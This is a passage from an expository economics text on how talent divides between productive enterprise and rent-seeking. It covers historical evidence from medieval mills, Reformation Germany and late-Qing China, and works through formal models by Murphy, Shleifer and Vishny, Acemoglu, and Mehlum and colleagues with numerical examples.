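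The Cistercians, a monastic order committed to simple living, built many of these mills and improved others they took over. They consumed little of what they produced, which left more to invest. They were also exempt from road and river tolls and from the tithe, the tenth of produce that other people owed to the Church. Suppose a new field costs 95 to work and yields a crop worth 100. A farmer who pays the tithe would keep 90 and lose 5, so he does not work the field, whereas the monks would keep all 100 and gain 5.

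Baumol called the monks the least clear-cut part of his story. Historians told him they had no ready explanation for the order's strong interest in business. One suggestion was that the monks wanted machines to do the manual work to leave more time for prayer, a motive that has little to do with tolls or tithes. Monasteries also had capital, many people to feed, and less reason than towns to fear that a besieging enemy would block the millstream and starve them. The monks' role may look larger than it was because they kept charters, which mention mills more often than most documents do.

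The mills are also hard to classify. After building a mill, the Cistercians were known to sue to stop their neighbours using animal-driven mills, and Baumol thought the prospect of such a monopoly may have been a stronger incentive than any gain in efficiency. His leading example of productive enterprise was thus partly a way of obtaining rents. Two other owners, who operated dams one upstream of the other, sued each other repeatedly from the second half of the thirteenth century until the start of the fifteenth, when the upstream operator could no longer pay the court fees.

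In the fourteenth century, the Hundred Years' War between England and France again raised the rewards of fighting. Inventors proposed a wind-driven war wagon, a many-barrelled gun and a diving suit for attacking ships from below. Mercenary companies sold their services to whichever side offered better terms and organised their own raids between contracts. The industrial expansion ended in the same century, but the plague also returned and killed a great many people, the climate seems to have cooled, and the Church clamped down on new ideas. Baumol said only that the renewed rewards for war probably played some part in the slowdown. That is hard to deny, but it doesn't establish how large that part was.

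His English evidence from later centuries shows how much the choice of career depends on the alternatives. In the Middle Ages, the custom of leaving everything to the eldest son had sent younger sons to war. By the eighteenth century, the same custom was sending them into commerce and industry, and their presence made such careers a little more respectable. Their alternatives had narrowed because kings had largely ended private war and the Monopolies Act of 1624 had abolished many of the royal grants that ambitious men used to seek.

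Historians sometimes disagree about what the payoffs were, which makes it harder to test the theory that talent follows them. Baumol cites Eric Hobsbawm's claim that the richest noble families in England at the end of the seventeenth century had more than ten times the income of rich merchants, and that they were the heirs of the winning side in the Civil War. If so, war had been the best-paid enterprise of the age. Other historians he cites found that the Civil War had redistributed little property in the end, and that the elite lived off royal charters and monopolies.

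### German graduates after the Reformation

A better test needs a change of rules that affects some people much more than other, similar people. *Religious Competition and Reallocation* (Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman, 2018) studies such a change in the German lands after 1517, when Martin Luther began his attack on the Catholic Church. Rulers who became Protestant closed monasteries and took much of their wealth. The paper finds clear signs that the ruler enriched himself in 16 of the 18 Protestant territories examined. In Hesse, he received about 40 per cent of monastic wealth. Protestant worship also needed far fewer clergy. Clever students therefore had worse prospects in the Church and better ones in a prince's administration.

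The researchers used a database of German university graduates, which records careers for about a quarter of those who graduated between 1480 and 1550. They sorted more than 400 job titles into church and secular occupations and compared the first jobs of 2,408 graduates. Graduates everywhere were increasingly taking secular jobs even before Luther, so simply comparing first jobs before and after the Reformation would have exaggerated his effect. The researchers therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group of interest. If the share taking church jobs fell by 5 points at universities that stayed Catholic and by 17 points at those that became Protestant, the method would attribute the 12-point difference to the Reformation.

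The actual estimate was 11.8 points, from a level of about 57 per cent before the Reformation. Before 1517 the two groups of universities had not differed significantly in trend, which makes it less likely that the gap would have opened anyway. Students also changed what they studied. Theology degrees fell from about 10 per cent of all degrees to under 2 per cent at Protestant universities. At Catholic universities they fell in the middle of the century but had recovered by 1600. Theology was the natural subject to drop when the Church was hiring fewer people, since 90 per cent of theology graduates held a church post at some point, compared with 53 per cent of other graduates.

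The evidence on where the graduates went is weaker. The estimated rise in administrative jobs was large, at 5 percentage points on a base of about 10 per cent, but narrowly missed the usual standards of statistical significance. Cantoni and colleagues found no shift of resources towards private business. New building moved from churches to palaces and government offices, and the researchers left the effect on efficiency to later work. The study is good evidence that able people move when the payoff structure changes, but it provides little evidence on whether society gained, since collecting taxes for a duke may be no more productive than collecting tithes for an abbot.

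The study also cannot separate the effect of payoffs from the effect of beliefs. Luther taught that people reach salvation by faith, which removed the best reason to become a monk just as the princes were closing the monasteries. Some graduates presumably avoided the Church because it no longer had a place for them, and others because they no longer believed in what it offered.

### The end of China's examinations

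The Chinese government abolished the imperial examinations in 1905, which made it possible to test the narrower claim about China. Bai asked whether people turned to modern business and foreign study once they could no longer compete for office through the examinations. According to the working paper, the rewards for passing had been large. Degree-holders made up about 2 per cent of the population and received about 24 per cent of national income. A government official took in around 5,000 taels of silver a year, most of it unofficially, while an unskilled labourer in Beijing earned about 33. Men who passed the lowest examination did so at 24 on average, and might study for another ten years to pass the higher ones.

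The examinations ended across the whole country at once, which left no unaffected region for comparison. Bai instead compared prefectures, the districts between the province and the county, using the quotas the government had set for how many candidates each could pass at the lowest level. These quotas bore little relation to population. Across 262 prefectures they averaged 136 places per million inhabitants, but ranged from 9 to more than 1,700. Abolition destroyed a good career prospect where the quota was generous, but took away little where it was tiny, because most people there had never had much chance of passing. If the examinations had been keeping able people out of modern activities, those activities should have grown faster after abolition in the prefectures with generous quotas.

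In the working paper, which covers 1896 to 1910, an increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of exam places per head, roughly a doubling, went with more modern activity after the exam was abolished. For a prefecture at the sample average, it went with 0.23 more new modern firms each year, or about one every four years, and 0.66 more students leaving for Japan each year. To count, a firm had to use machinery, employ more than 30 people and have substantial capital and output. The relation between quotas and modern activity was stable before abolition and then suddenly strengthened.

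Prefectures with larger quotas might still have had some other advantage that became useful after 1905, such as political connections. Bai therefore compared prefectures on either side of an old tax threshold. Under the Ming dynasty, which ended in 1644, the state classed a prefecture as important if it owed more than 150,000 piculs of agricultural tax, and the Qing later gave important prefectures larger quotas. A prefecture just above the threshold should differ little from one just below it, except that it was likely to receive more places. The comparison showed the same pattern. This is much stronger evidence than the contrast between Sung China and medieval Europe, because the prefectures shared a government and a written culture, and the examinations were abolished in all of them at the same time.

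The study also bears on the spread of inventions, the subject of Baumol's third proposition. The firms were all mechanised, so an increase in their number meant wider use of Western technology. Some evidence suggests that abler people were making the move. Before abolition, Chinese students in Japan took an average of 4.69 years after arrival to enter a school. Afterwards they took 2.46 years, with the largest falls among students from prefectures with generous quotas. But the results for firms compare places rather than individuals, so they do not show that disappointed candidates founded the new companies. They also measure how many firms opened, not how much those firms added to output.

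The rules changed less abruptly than the date suggests. The court abolished the traditional essay form in 1901 and approved a plan to phase out the examinations in January 1904. *The longer abolition of the Chinese imperial examination system* (2023) describes how the court also began offering titles that year to attract applicants to the new modern schools. Some of the young men who took up modern subjects may therefore have been seeking the same official standing as their fathers. This makes foreign study a weaker sign of productive enterprise than a new factory.

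Some of those who lost a career in government turned to revolution rather than to business or science. Bai and Jia (2016), in *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability*, used the quotas of the same 262 prefectures to study political unrest. After the examinations were abolished, people in prefectures with more places per head were more likely to take part in revolutionary activity, and those prefectures saw more of the uprisings that brought down the empire in 1911. Abolition had taken away a reason for ambitious men to support the existing order.

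## Why the ablest people may choose rent-seeking

The German and Chinese studies counted how many people changed careers, but growth may depend more on who those people are. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1991), in *The Allocation of Talent*, explain why rent-seeking can attract a country's ablest people in particular. One of their examples is the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, whose main occupation in eighteenth-century France was collecting taxes.

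Their explanation rests on returns to ability, which Baumol did not discuss. These measure how fast earnings in an activity rise with skill. Most listeners would rather hear the best singer than the second best, and recordings let one singer reach all of them, so a small difference in talent makes a large difference in income. Law, government and business also reward small advantages heavily, but they don't require a rare gift like a singer's voice. A person with great intelligence and energy could succeed in any of them, and will choose the one where being exceptional pays best.

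### How earnings can rise faster than ability

The model begins with an economy that makes a single good and has no rent-seekers. People live for one period and either work for a wage or run a firm. They differ only in ability, A, which measures how much they can improve the technology they use. Someone with an ability of 1 leaves it as it was, while someone with an ability of 1.04 gets 4 per cent more out of it. An entrepreneur earns

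profit = s·A·F(H) − w·H

where s is the technology available to everyone, H is the labour she hires, F(H) is what that labour would produce if s and A were both 1, and w is the wage. H adds up the workers' ability, not their number, so a worker of ability A earns w·A, and someone twice as able earns twice as much.

An entrepreneur's income rises more than in proportion to her ability, because greater ability raises the whole firm's output without raising the wages of its existing staff. Suppose a firm sells 100 of output, pays 50 in wages and makes a profit of 50. With the same staff, an owner who was 10 per cent abler would sell 110 and still pay 50, so her profit would be 60, or 20 per cent higher. She would also hire more labour, since each worker produces more in her firm, until the last unit adds just enough output to cover its wage, or s·A·F′(H) = w. If output rises with the square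 root of labour, she hires 21 per cent more, sells 121, pays 60.5 in wages and keeps 60.5.

How far she expands depends on how quickly extra labour becomes less useful. Economists measure this by the elasticity of output with respect to labour, the percentage by which output rises when a firm hires 1 per cent more labour. If F(H) = H^β, the elasticity is β, and profit is proportional to A raised to the power 1/(1 − β). With an elasticity of 0.5, as in the example, profit rises with the square of ability. With an elasticity of 0.8 it rises with the fifth power, so an owner who is 10 per cent abler makes 61 per cent more. At an elasticity of 1 nothing limits the size of a firm, and the ablest entrepreneur takes the whole market. *Authority, Control, and the Distribution of Earnings* (1982) describes a similar effect inside large organisations, where a top manager's talent affects everyone down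 the chain of command. The size of the firm a manager controls rises more than in proportion to her ability, which makes pay more unequal than ability.

People above a certain level of ability therefore run firms, and the rest work for them. The wage adjusts until firms demand as much labour as workers supply.

Technology improves because people copy the best firm. The technology available to everyone in each period is the previous period's technology multiplied by the ability of the previous period's best entrepreneur. If her ability is 1.04, everybody starts the next period with technology that is 4 per cent better, and wages, profits and output all grow by 4 per cent a period. She earns nothing from the benefit to later periods, but with only one industry this does no harm, because she would have run a firm anyway.

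The ablest people's choice of industry can do harm even when every industry is useful. Murphy and colleagues suppose that there are two industries and that firms can grow more easily in the first. The ablest entrepreneurs all choose the first industry, and the less able ones run the second. The second-ablest person in the country would do the most good leading the second industry, where everyone would copy her, but she earns more as the second-best in the first. The second industry therefore grows more slowly than it could, even though no one is seeking a rent in the usual sense. They make a similar point about athletes, who would rather be the tenth-best tennis player than the best volleyball player because far more people pay to watch tennis.

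### When rent-seekers take a share

Murphy and colleagues then return to a single industry and add rent-seekers, who take a share T of every entrepreneur's profit through bribes, fees, taxes and similar charges. Together they collect T·Y, where Y is the total profit of all firms. They divide this sum according to their ability and the size of their staff, so that each earns

income = T·Y × (A·G(H) ÷ the total of A·G(H) for all rent-seekers) − w·H

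where H is now the labour a rent-seeker hires, such as clerks or soldiers, and G describes how much that labour helps, as F does for a firm. A tax collector who is twice as able collects twice as much with the same staff, and can also profitably employ a larger one. Rent-seeking thus has increasing returns to ability for the same reasons as running a firm.

Losing a share T of profit makes running a firm less attractive relative to other careers. It does not change the size of any particular firm, because an entrepreneur who keeps 60 per cent of her profit still does best by making that profit as large as possible.

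The ablest people choose the activity that lets them spread their ability over the larger operation, which is the one whose function, F or G, has the higher elasticity. If that is production, the ablest run firms, the next group seeks rents, and the least able are workers. The best entrepreneur is still the ablest person in the country, so technology grows as fast as it would without rent-seeking. Output is lower, because some workers serve rent-seekers and some people who would have run firms seek rents instead. The percentage loss stays constant, so if output is 10 per cent lower in the first period, it will also be 10 per cent lower in the thirty-fifth.

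If rent-seeking can be scaled up more easily, the order of the top two groups is reversed. The ablest people seek rents, and the best entrepreneur is only as able as the best person they leave behind. Suppose the ablest person has an ability of 1.04 and everyone above 1.02 seeks rents. Output then grows by 2 per cent a period instead of 4. After 35 periods it has doubled, whereas with the ablest person running a firm it would have multiplied by about 3.9. This case has three separate losses:

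1. Rent-seekers employ people who would otherwise have produced something, and their hiring raises the wage that firms must pay.
2. The least able entrepreneurs, whose firms were barely worth running, close them and become workers because they would keep only part of the profit.
3. The ablest people no longer improve the technology that everyone else would later have copied.

The first two losses lower the level of output, but only the third lowers its growth rate. The third loss also provides a mechanism for Baumol's third proposition, because the division of enterprise between production and rent-seeking affects growth by changing who leads production.

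### What happens when the share falls

In the model, the ablest rent-seekers are the last to switch to running firms when T is cut. Suppose running a firm earns 100 × A² before rent-seekers take their share, and seeking rents earns 20 × A⁴. The government then cuts that share from 40 to 20 per cent. Rent-seekers have half as much to divide, but some of them leave, so the income of those who stay falls only to 15 × A⁴. The table exaggerates the differences in ability to make the pattern clearer.

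| | Running a firm | Seeking rents |
|---|---|---|
| Clara, ability 1.5, share of 40% | 135 | 101 |
| Clara, share of 20% | 180 | 76 |
| David, ability 2, share of 40% | 240 | 320 |
| David, share of 20% | 320 | 240 |
| Ewa, ability 3, share of 40% | 540 | 1,620 |
| Ewa, share of 20% | 720 | 1,215 |

Clara runs a firm in both cases, and the cut brings David into production. Ewa, the ablest, loses 405 but still does far better by seeking rents. Her advantage over David is much larger in rent-seeking than in production, so changes that move him into production don't move her. Any share above zero leaves some people seeking rents, because the rent-seekers always divide all of T·Y, and if nearly everyone gave up, the few who stayed would become rich.

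Baumol's hope that a government could redirect enterprise by changing payoffs mostly holds up, even when the ablest people seek rents. When rent-seeking scales better than production, every rent-seeker is abler than every entrepreneur, so anyone who switches becomes the new leader in production. A single cut in T therefore raises the growth rate permanently. If the cut raises the best entrepreneur's ability from 1.02 to 1.025, output multiplies by about 2.4 over 35 periods instead of 2, even though the person with an ability of 1.04 still seeks rents. As T approaches zero, only a handful of people at the very top remain in rent-seeking, and the best entrepreneur is almost as able as they are. When production scales better, the same cut raises output but not its growth rate.

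Baumol thought a reform could shift enterprise towards production without leading anyone to change occupation. He wrote that the Monopolies Act of 1624 could have done this by making more rent-seekers fail, even if it led nobody to switch to farming or industry.

In the model, T determines how much rent-seeking pays in total, but what the ablest people do depends on how steeply its pay rises with ability. Suppose the government leaves the share at 40 per cent but forbids any tax collector to cover more than a few districts, so that nobody can earn more than 500 from rents. If nothing else changes, Ewa now runs a firm, because it earns her 540. David still seeks rents, since the 320 he earns from them was already under the limit. The cut in T, by contrast, moved David out of rent-seeking but could not move Ewa.

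### Why rent-seeking so often pays talent better

In the model, either production or rent-seeking can scale better. Murphy and colleagues think rent-seeking has attracted the most talented people in most countries and periods, with Britain during the Industrial Revolution and the United States in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries among the exceptions. They explain this with three factors, only the second of which is in the formal model.

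The first is the size of the market. A successful innovator usually wins part of the market for one product, and only for a while. A rent-seeker can compete for land, buildings and other wealth that a country has built up over generations. Where the government, army or Church is powerful, rising through it gives a person control over much of this wealth. Where property rights are unclear, so that a bribe or a lawsuit can change who owns something, even someone without an official post can try to take it.

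The second factor is how large an operation one person can run. A surgeon can operate for at most 16 hours a day, while an inventor can put her idea into a product and sell it to any number of people. She still needs a firm that can grow, though, and in many poor countries she would need a licence to add capacity and could not easily borrow. Officials with wide discretion face fewer limits. Rent-seekers may also create the limits that firms face, since a rule against expansion gives a factory owner a reason to pay for an exemption.

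The third is the contract, which Murphy and colleagues consider perhaps the most important. Talented people prefer work in which they keep what their talent earns. In India, people have paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for posts that allocate irrigation water. The water is supposed to be free, but the official can charge farmers for it and keep the money. A speculator's profits and a litigator's winnings are also easy to measure and reward. An engineer on a large team may improve a car greatly without anyone knowing how much she contributed. Murphy and colleagues suggest that the car industry drew more talent in its early days partly because able people could start their own firms.

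All of these factors matter relative to what other careers offer. Talented Japanese may have become inventors in manufacturing because law and government paid even less, not because manufacturers paid especially well. A country could therefore gain engineers without raising their pay if other careers paid less.

Murphy and colleagues support this part of the argument with examples and do not measure how quickly returns diminish in either activity. Later research has measured returns to talent in finance, which is partly productive and partly rent-seeking. Murphy and colleagues accept that traders bring prices closer to what assets are worth, but think traders gain mainly at the expense of less astute people. In *Returns to Talent and the Finance Wage Premium*, Célérier and Vallée (2019) used a feature of French higher education to measure talent and found that pay rises faster with talent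 in finance than in other industries. The size of the projects people handle also rises faster with talent there, as the model would require. In a 2015 draft, they estimated that the wage returns to talent in finance were three times those in the rest of the economy.

Steep pay does not necessarily attract abler people. *Since you're so rich, you must be really smart*, a study of Swedish records that include test scores and school results, found no evidence that finance had recruited abler people as its wages rose, either on average or at the top. The French result concerns what finance pays for talent, but the model also requires that abler people follow the pay, which is what the Swedish study tested. Murphy and colleagues' own comparison of countries by their shares of engineering and law students cannot show that they do, because it counts students without measuring their ability.

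### Shutting a group out of rent-seeking

The model also has the uncomfortable implication that discrimination can raise growth. Suppose the ablest people prefer rent-seeking, and the dominant group bars a minority from the army and the government. The ablest members of the minority must then do something else. If they run firms, the best entrepreneur in the country is abler than before, and growth rises. Members of the dominant group gain too, because they have fewer competitors for rents and can take a share of larger profits.

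Murphy and colleagues suggest that competition for such posts may partly explain why Jews in Europe, the Chinese in Malaysia, and Indians and Lebanese in Africa were kept out of many of them. They offer no evidence that this was the motive. They describe the faster growth as an inadvertent benefit of discrimination, and add that barring a minority from entrepreneurship would hurt both the minority and the majority.

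The predicted effect is suspiciously large. If abilities range up to 1.04 in both groups, excluding the minority raises growth from 2 per cent to 4, even if the minority is 1 per cent of the population, because one member at the top of the range is enough to produce the full effect. The prediction also requires the excluded group to keep its profits, or at least to lose no more of them than other entrepreneurs do. A group with no allies in the army or the courts may struggle to stop officials taking more, and its ablest members would then have less reason to build large firms.

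### How much depends on the assumptions

The model describes each person's talent with a single number, so the best potential inventor is also the best potential tax collector. Murphy and colleagues support this with the examples of Lavoisier and Talleyrand, a French bishop with a large tax income who proved very good at business after escaping to the United States, but two exceptional men are weak evidence about people in general. Anna and Ben, from the earlier example, had different talents. If the pay from lawsuits doubled and the pay from pumps stayed the same, Ben would give up clerical work to sue people, but Anna would keep building pumps, so the economy would lose a clerk but no inventor. Baumol's jigsaw puzzle, with its differently shaped pieces, allows for such differences in talent. Rent-seeking reduces growth in the way Murphy and colleagues describe only to the extent that it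 attracts people who would also have been good at innovating.

The same measure of ability also has to account for both the pace of technical progress and the inequality of earnings. If the ablest person has an ability of 1.04, then even when profit rises with the fifth power of ability, she earns only about 22 per cent more than an entrepreneur with an ability of 1. Real fortunes are far more unequal. To match them, the model needs either an elasticity very close to 1 or much wider differences in ability. Those wider differences would make growth implausibly fast unless each period lasted for most of a working life.

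The assumption that one person determines growth simplifies the mathematics, but it can mislead in both directions. Under it, if a hundred people have abilities between 1.039 and 1.04 and all but one become tax collectors, growth hardly changes as long as the last one runs a firm. Jaimovich and Rebelo (2012), in *Non-linear Effects of Taxation on Growth*, instead let every innovator add new products in proportion to ability, and assume that a few people are vastly more productive than the rest. They cite research finding that almost half of patents received at most one citation from later patents, while fewer than one in a thousand received more than 100.

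In their model the alternative to innovating is ordinary paid work, so a tax on profits from innovation drives out the weakest innovators first. Suppose ten innovators contribute 50, 20, 10, 6, 4, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 per cent of a country's progress. A moderate tax that drives out the last five reduces progress by a tenth. A very high tax that also drives out the largest contributor removes most of what remains. This fits two observations that had seemed hard to reconcile. Countries' tax rates are generally unrelated to their growth, yet growth suffered badly in China after 1949 and in India under its permit system, when both countries took away much of the reward for investing.

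When the two models are combined, it matters even more which activity scales better. If production does, rent-seeking attracts people from the middle of the ability range and the country loses little progress, but if rent-seeking attracts people from the top, losing a single person could halve the country's progress. Jaimovich and Rebelo also criticise several growth models because growth in them stays constant even as tax rates approach 100 per cent. The same criticism applies to the 1991 model when production scales better, because the ablest person then runs a firm no matter how much of the profit rent-seekers take.

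Murphy and colleagues also fix T, the share of profits that entrepreneurs lose, from outside the model, though they grant that it might depend on a country's income or the stability of its government. With T fixed, a brilliant new tax collector takes revenue from other tax collectors, not more from entrepreneurs. In practice she would probably also find profits that her colleagues had missed, so the model may understate the harm that talented rent-seekers do. The model also applies the same T to every firm. Murphy and colleagues note that in some countries officials own businesses and use their posts to protect them from bribes and competition. Such an official is an entrepreneur who pays a low T, but he spends much of his time securing it.

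Finally, the model assumes that rent-seekers produce nothing. Murphy and colleagues call this sharp distinction exaggerated, since few activities are purely productive or purely rent-seeking. Able lawyers can make contracts more reliable, which helps firms grow, and an able entrepreneur earns part of her profit by taking customers from competitors. Both facts reduce what a country gains when a talented person leaves law for business. The country could even lose from the move if it already had many good firms and few lawyers capable of enforcing their contracts.

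## How rent-seeking sustains itself

Each new rent-seeker changes what everyone else can earn, because he leaves less for producers to keep and less for other rent-seekers to take. If producers lose more than rent-seekers do, rent-seeking becomes relatively more attractive as it spreads. Two countries with the same laws can then end up with very different amounts of it. In the 1991 model, by contrast, rent-seekers take a fixed share of profits however many there are, and Baumol mostly treated payoffs as something that rules set and people respond to.

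In *Why Is Rent-Seeking So Costly to Growth?*, Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1993) used this idea to explain why insecure property does so much damage. They argued that countries such as Peru and Equatorial Guinea had failed to grow at all because rent-seeking has increasing returns and because rent-seeking by officials hurts innovators most.

### More rent-seekers can make rent-seeking pay

The returns to ability in the 1991 model depend on one person's skill. Increasing returns here depend on how much rent-seeking there is in the whole country. *Why Is Rent-Seeking So Costly to Growth?* names three sources:

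1. Rent-seeking can be expensive to set up but cheap to expand. A country needs a legal code before anyone can sue, but each further lawsuit then costs little.
2. Attack creates a demand for defence. When some people sue or raid, others have to hire lawyers or guards.
3. Rent-seekers are safer in numbers. If an anti-corruption office can investigate 20 officials a year, each of 40 bribe-takers has an even chance of being investigated, but each of 400 has a chance of only one in twenty.

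Murphy and colleagues then describe a farm economy with more than one equilibrium, meaning a division of people among activities in which nobody would earn more by switching. In the good equilibrium, nobody seeks rents. In the bad one, there are so many rent-seekers that they reduce each other's gains, and everyone earns a bare subsistence.

A hypothetical example shows how rent-seeking can sustain itself. A farmer can grow a cash crop worth 10, which raiders can steal, or a subsistence crop worth 4, which they cannot. Each raider can take at most 6. If there are no raiders, farmers earn 10, so nobody gains by turning to raiding. If there are four raiders for every five farmers, the average farmer keeps only 5.2, so raiding pays better and more people take it up. Raiders together can take at most 6 from each farmer, because farmers left with less than 4 would switch to the subsistence crop.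 Once there are three raiders for every two farmers, the three share 12, so everyone earns 4 and nobody gains by switching.

Slightly better protection doesn't help a country in this position. If new fences cut the most a raider can take from 6 to 5, nothing changes, because crowding had already reduced each raider's takings to 4. The bad equilibrium disappears only when the limit falls below 4. Murphy and colleagues conclude that it "will not be affected by minor improvements of property rights". The fences would still help a country that had not yet reached the bad equilibrium. With them, raiding starts to pay better than farming only when raiders outnumber farmers, whereas without them it does so once there are more than two raiders for every three farmers.

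### Why officials burden new ventures most

Private rent-seeking includes theft and lawsuits, while public rent-seeking includes officials demanding bribes for permits. Murphy and colleagues argue that public rent-seeking does more harm to innovation than to routine production. An established firm already has most of its permits, licences and import quotas, but a new firm has to get them from officials who can demand bribes. New firms also have no lobby, little cash for bribes and little collateral for loans. Their projects tend to be slow and risky, so officials can wait to see which ones succeed and then demand a share.

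Even if officials treat every business alike, taking a share of profits discourages risky projects more than safe ones. Suppose a baker can spend 10 on a new branch that is certain to bring in 15. An inventor can spend 10 on a machine that has a one in four chance of bringing in 60 and otherwise brings in nothing. Both would gain 5 on average. If officials take half of every profit, the baker keeps 2.5 and goes ahead. The inventor would keep 25 if the machine worked but still lose 10 if it failed, so she would lose 1.25 on average and abandons the project.

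Murphy and colleagues expect people and capital to move into established production or public rent-seeking, and growth to fall sharply. They support this with examples, including post-communist Russia and African agriculture, rather than measurements. In some trades, the burden of public rent-seeking may fall more heavily on large factories than on start-ups, because a large factory is easier for officials to find and harder to move.

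### A tipping point between two careers

Acemoglu (1995), in *Reward structures and the allocation of talent*, asked why payoffs differ between societies in the first place. In his model, identical people choose between entrepreneurship and rent-seeking, and p is the share who choose rent-seeking. An entrepreneur invests x at a cost of c(x) and produces α + x, where α is what she would produce without investing. With probability p she meets a rent-seeker, such as a customs official who wants a bribe, and keeps only a fraction q of her output. A rent-seeker meets an entrepreneur with probability 1 − p and collects a bribe of R(p). If some people choose each career, the two careers must pay the same:

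(1 − p + pq)(α + x) − c(x) = (1 − p)R(p)

The left side is what an entrepreneur expects to earn, and the right side is what a rent-seeker expects. Both fall as p rises, because entrepreneurs meet more rent-seekers and rent-seekers meet fewer entrepreneurs. The two sides can therefore be equal at more than one value of p.

This example is simpler than Acemoglu's model. An entrepreneur spends 2 to produce 10, but loses all 10 if she meets a rent-seeker, who gets only 5 of it. If people meet at random and a share p of them are rent-seekers, a producer earns 10(1 − p) − 2 on average and a rent-seeker earns 5(1 − p).

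| Share of rent-seekers | Production pays | Rent-seeking pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1 |

Below 0.6, production pays better, so people leave rent-seeking until none are left in it. Above 0.6, both careers pay badly but production pays worse, so people move into rent-seeking until no producers are left to take from. Everyone then earns nothing, but anyone who returned to production alone would spend 2 and lose whatever she made. At exactly 0.6, nobody gains by switching, but the balance is unstable because a small change in either direction keeps growing.

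The trap in this example depends on waste, as when a thief tears out a factory's wiring and sells it for scrap. If a victim loses L and the taker gains G, production pays 8 − Lp and rent-seeking pays G(1 − p). The advantage of production is therefore

8 − G − (L − G)p

The advantage of producing over seeking rents shrinks as rent-seeking spreads only if victims' losses, L, are larger than takers' gains, G. If L and G are equal, the advantage is 8 − G whatever the value of p, and there is no tipping point. Everyone produces if both are 5, and everyone seeks rents if both are 10. Rent-seeking must therefore be wasteful for the trap to exist, but L must also exceed 8. Otherwise, production would pay at least as well even when everyone else was seeking rents.

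The farm example had a trap without any waste. Each raider in that example could keep taking 6 until raiders outnumbered farmers, whereas in the linear example each additional rent-seeker makes it harder for the others to find a victim.

Acemoglu's entrepreneurs can also change how much they invest. They bear the whole cost of an investment but expect to keep only the fraction 1 − p + pq of the return. If q is 0.5 and p is 0.6, an entrepreneur expects to keep 70 per cent, so she stops investing when one more unit of output would cost 0.7. Society would gain from any unit that cost less than 1. The fear of rent-seekers reduces output even in firms that never meet one. When rent-seeking declines, entrepreneurs keep all their revenue more often and also invest more, which further increases the gain from production.

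Even when entrepreneurs can cut their investment, rent-seeking sustains itself only if rent-seekers receive less than entrepreneurs lose. If they received all of it, the advantage of production would simplify to q(α + x) − c(x). As p rises, investment x falls, but this difference grows, because each unit of investment that entrepreneurs give up would have cost them more than q. So if production paid better with no rent-seeking, it would pay better at every level of rent-seeking. In Acemoglu's worked example, victims lose nearly everything and rent-seekers receive only part of it. He notes that the multiple equilibria disappear if rent-seekers capture nearly all of what victims lose.

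His model has at least three equilibria if production pays more than rent-seeking when nobody seeks rents, but less at some higher level of rent-seeking. The equilibrium without rent-seeking is stable. In the simplest case, there are two others, a tipping point with moderate rent-seeking, like 0.6 above, and a stable equilibrium with more. Some people produce even in the worst equilibrium, because an entrepreneur who keeps a fraction q of her output can earn something however common rent-seekers are. Everyone, including the rent-seekers, earns less in an equilibrium with more rent-seeking. Relative payoffs differ between the equilibria even though the supply of talent and the laws are the same.

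### Careers chosen for life

In the second part of Acemoglu's model, people choose a career when they start work and cannot change it. The share of rent-seekers therefore changes only as old people die and young ones replace them.

Suppose two countries have the payoffs in the table above, and each replaces 5 per cent of its people every year. For simplicity, assume newcomers choose whichever occupation currently earns more. In the first country, half the people are rent-seekers, so entrepreneurs earn 3 and rent-seekers 2.5. All the newcomers become entrepreneurs, and the share of rent-seekers falls to 0.475 after a year and keeps falling. In the second country, the share is 0.7, so entrepreneurs earn 1 and rent-seekers 1.5. All the newcomers become rent-seekers, and the share rises to 0.715 after a year. Newcomers in both countries want the same things and live under the same laws, but they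 face different payoffs because earlier generations left different shares of rent-seekers.

The newcomers in Acemoglu's model also consider what later generations will do. Near the tipping point, this can make either outcome possible, because anyone who expects rent-seeking to spread has a reason to join it. Further away, the starting share determines which way the country goes. Acemoglu compares this with work by the economist Jean Tirole, in which a generation known for corruption leaves its successors little reason to build a good reputation.

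On Baumol's account, better rules help for as long as they stay in force, but in the example a temporary measure can have a permanent effect. The second country's government could pay every entrepreneur 0.6 a year, more than the present gap of 0.5. All the newcomers would then choose production, the share of rent-seekers would fall below 0.6 in the fourth year, and the government could stop paying. A small permanent reform might achieve nothing. If better locks cut what a rent-seeker salvages from 5 to 4.8, the tipping point would rise only to about 0.615, and the second country would stay in the trap.

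### Growing out of the trap

*Predator or prey?* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2003) describes how a country can escape without any such push. Entrepreneurs in the model choose between running a modern firm and extorting money from one. The paper mentions Russia, where criminal gangs controlled 40,000 businesses in 1994. Predators receive everything that firms pay, so the trap does not depend on waste. As in the farm example, predators crowd each other only when they outnumber their victims.

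The model also accounts for the size of the market. Each new firm raises national income, which increases demand for other firms' goods. Because a firm has fixed costs, its profit grows faster than its sales, while a predator who takes a share of sales gains only in proportion to them. Suppose a firm earns 40 per cent of its sales before a fixed cost of 10, and a predator demands 15 per cent of sales. If sales double from 100 to 200, the firm's profit before paying the predator rises from 30 to 70, while the predator's take rises from 15 to 30.

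| | Sales of 50 | Sales of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before extortion | 10 | 38 |
| Payment to the predator | 7.5 | 18 |
| Left for the firm | 2.5 | 20 |

If there is one predator for every firm, predators in the small market earn three times as much as firms, so more people turn to extortion. In the large market, firms earn more than predators even though every firm pays extortion, so the trap disappears.

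A poor country can reach that point if enough new entrepreneurs keep arriving. Some of them start firms even in the trap, because too many people already compete at extortion. As the number of firms grows, so does the market, and eventually production pays better for everyone. But if few people become entrepreneurs, or predators demand too large a share, the country stays in the trap. Mehlum and colleagues point out that neither the 1993 model nor Acemoglu's has such an internal way out. They add that law enforcement takes a smaller share of income in a rich country, so the trap is easier to avoid once a country has grown.

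In the rent-seeking trap, a lower rate of extortion benefits even the predators. Some of them switch to production, so the rest have more firms to extort and fewer competitors, and both producers and predators end up earning more.

Mehlum and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic to assume no entrepreneur has scruples. They suggest adding some people who would never extort money and others who would do nothing else. The trap would remain as long as there were enough opportunists, willing to do either, for some to be in each career. On this account, a country can be stuck without being full of dishonest people, but it could escape if enough of them refused to extort, however well extortion paid.

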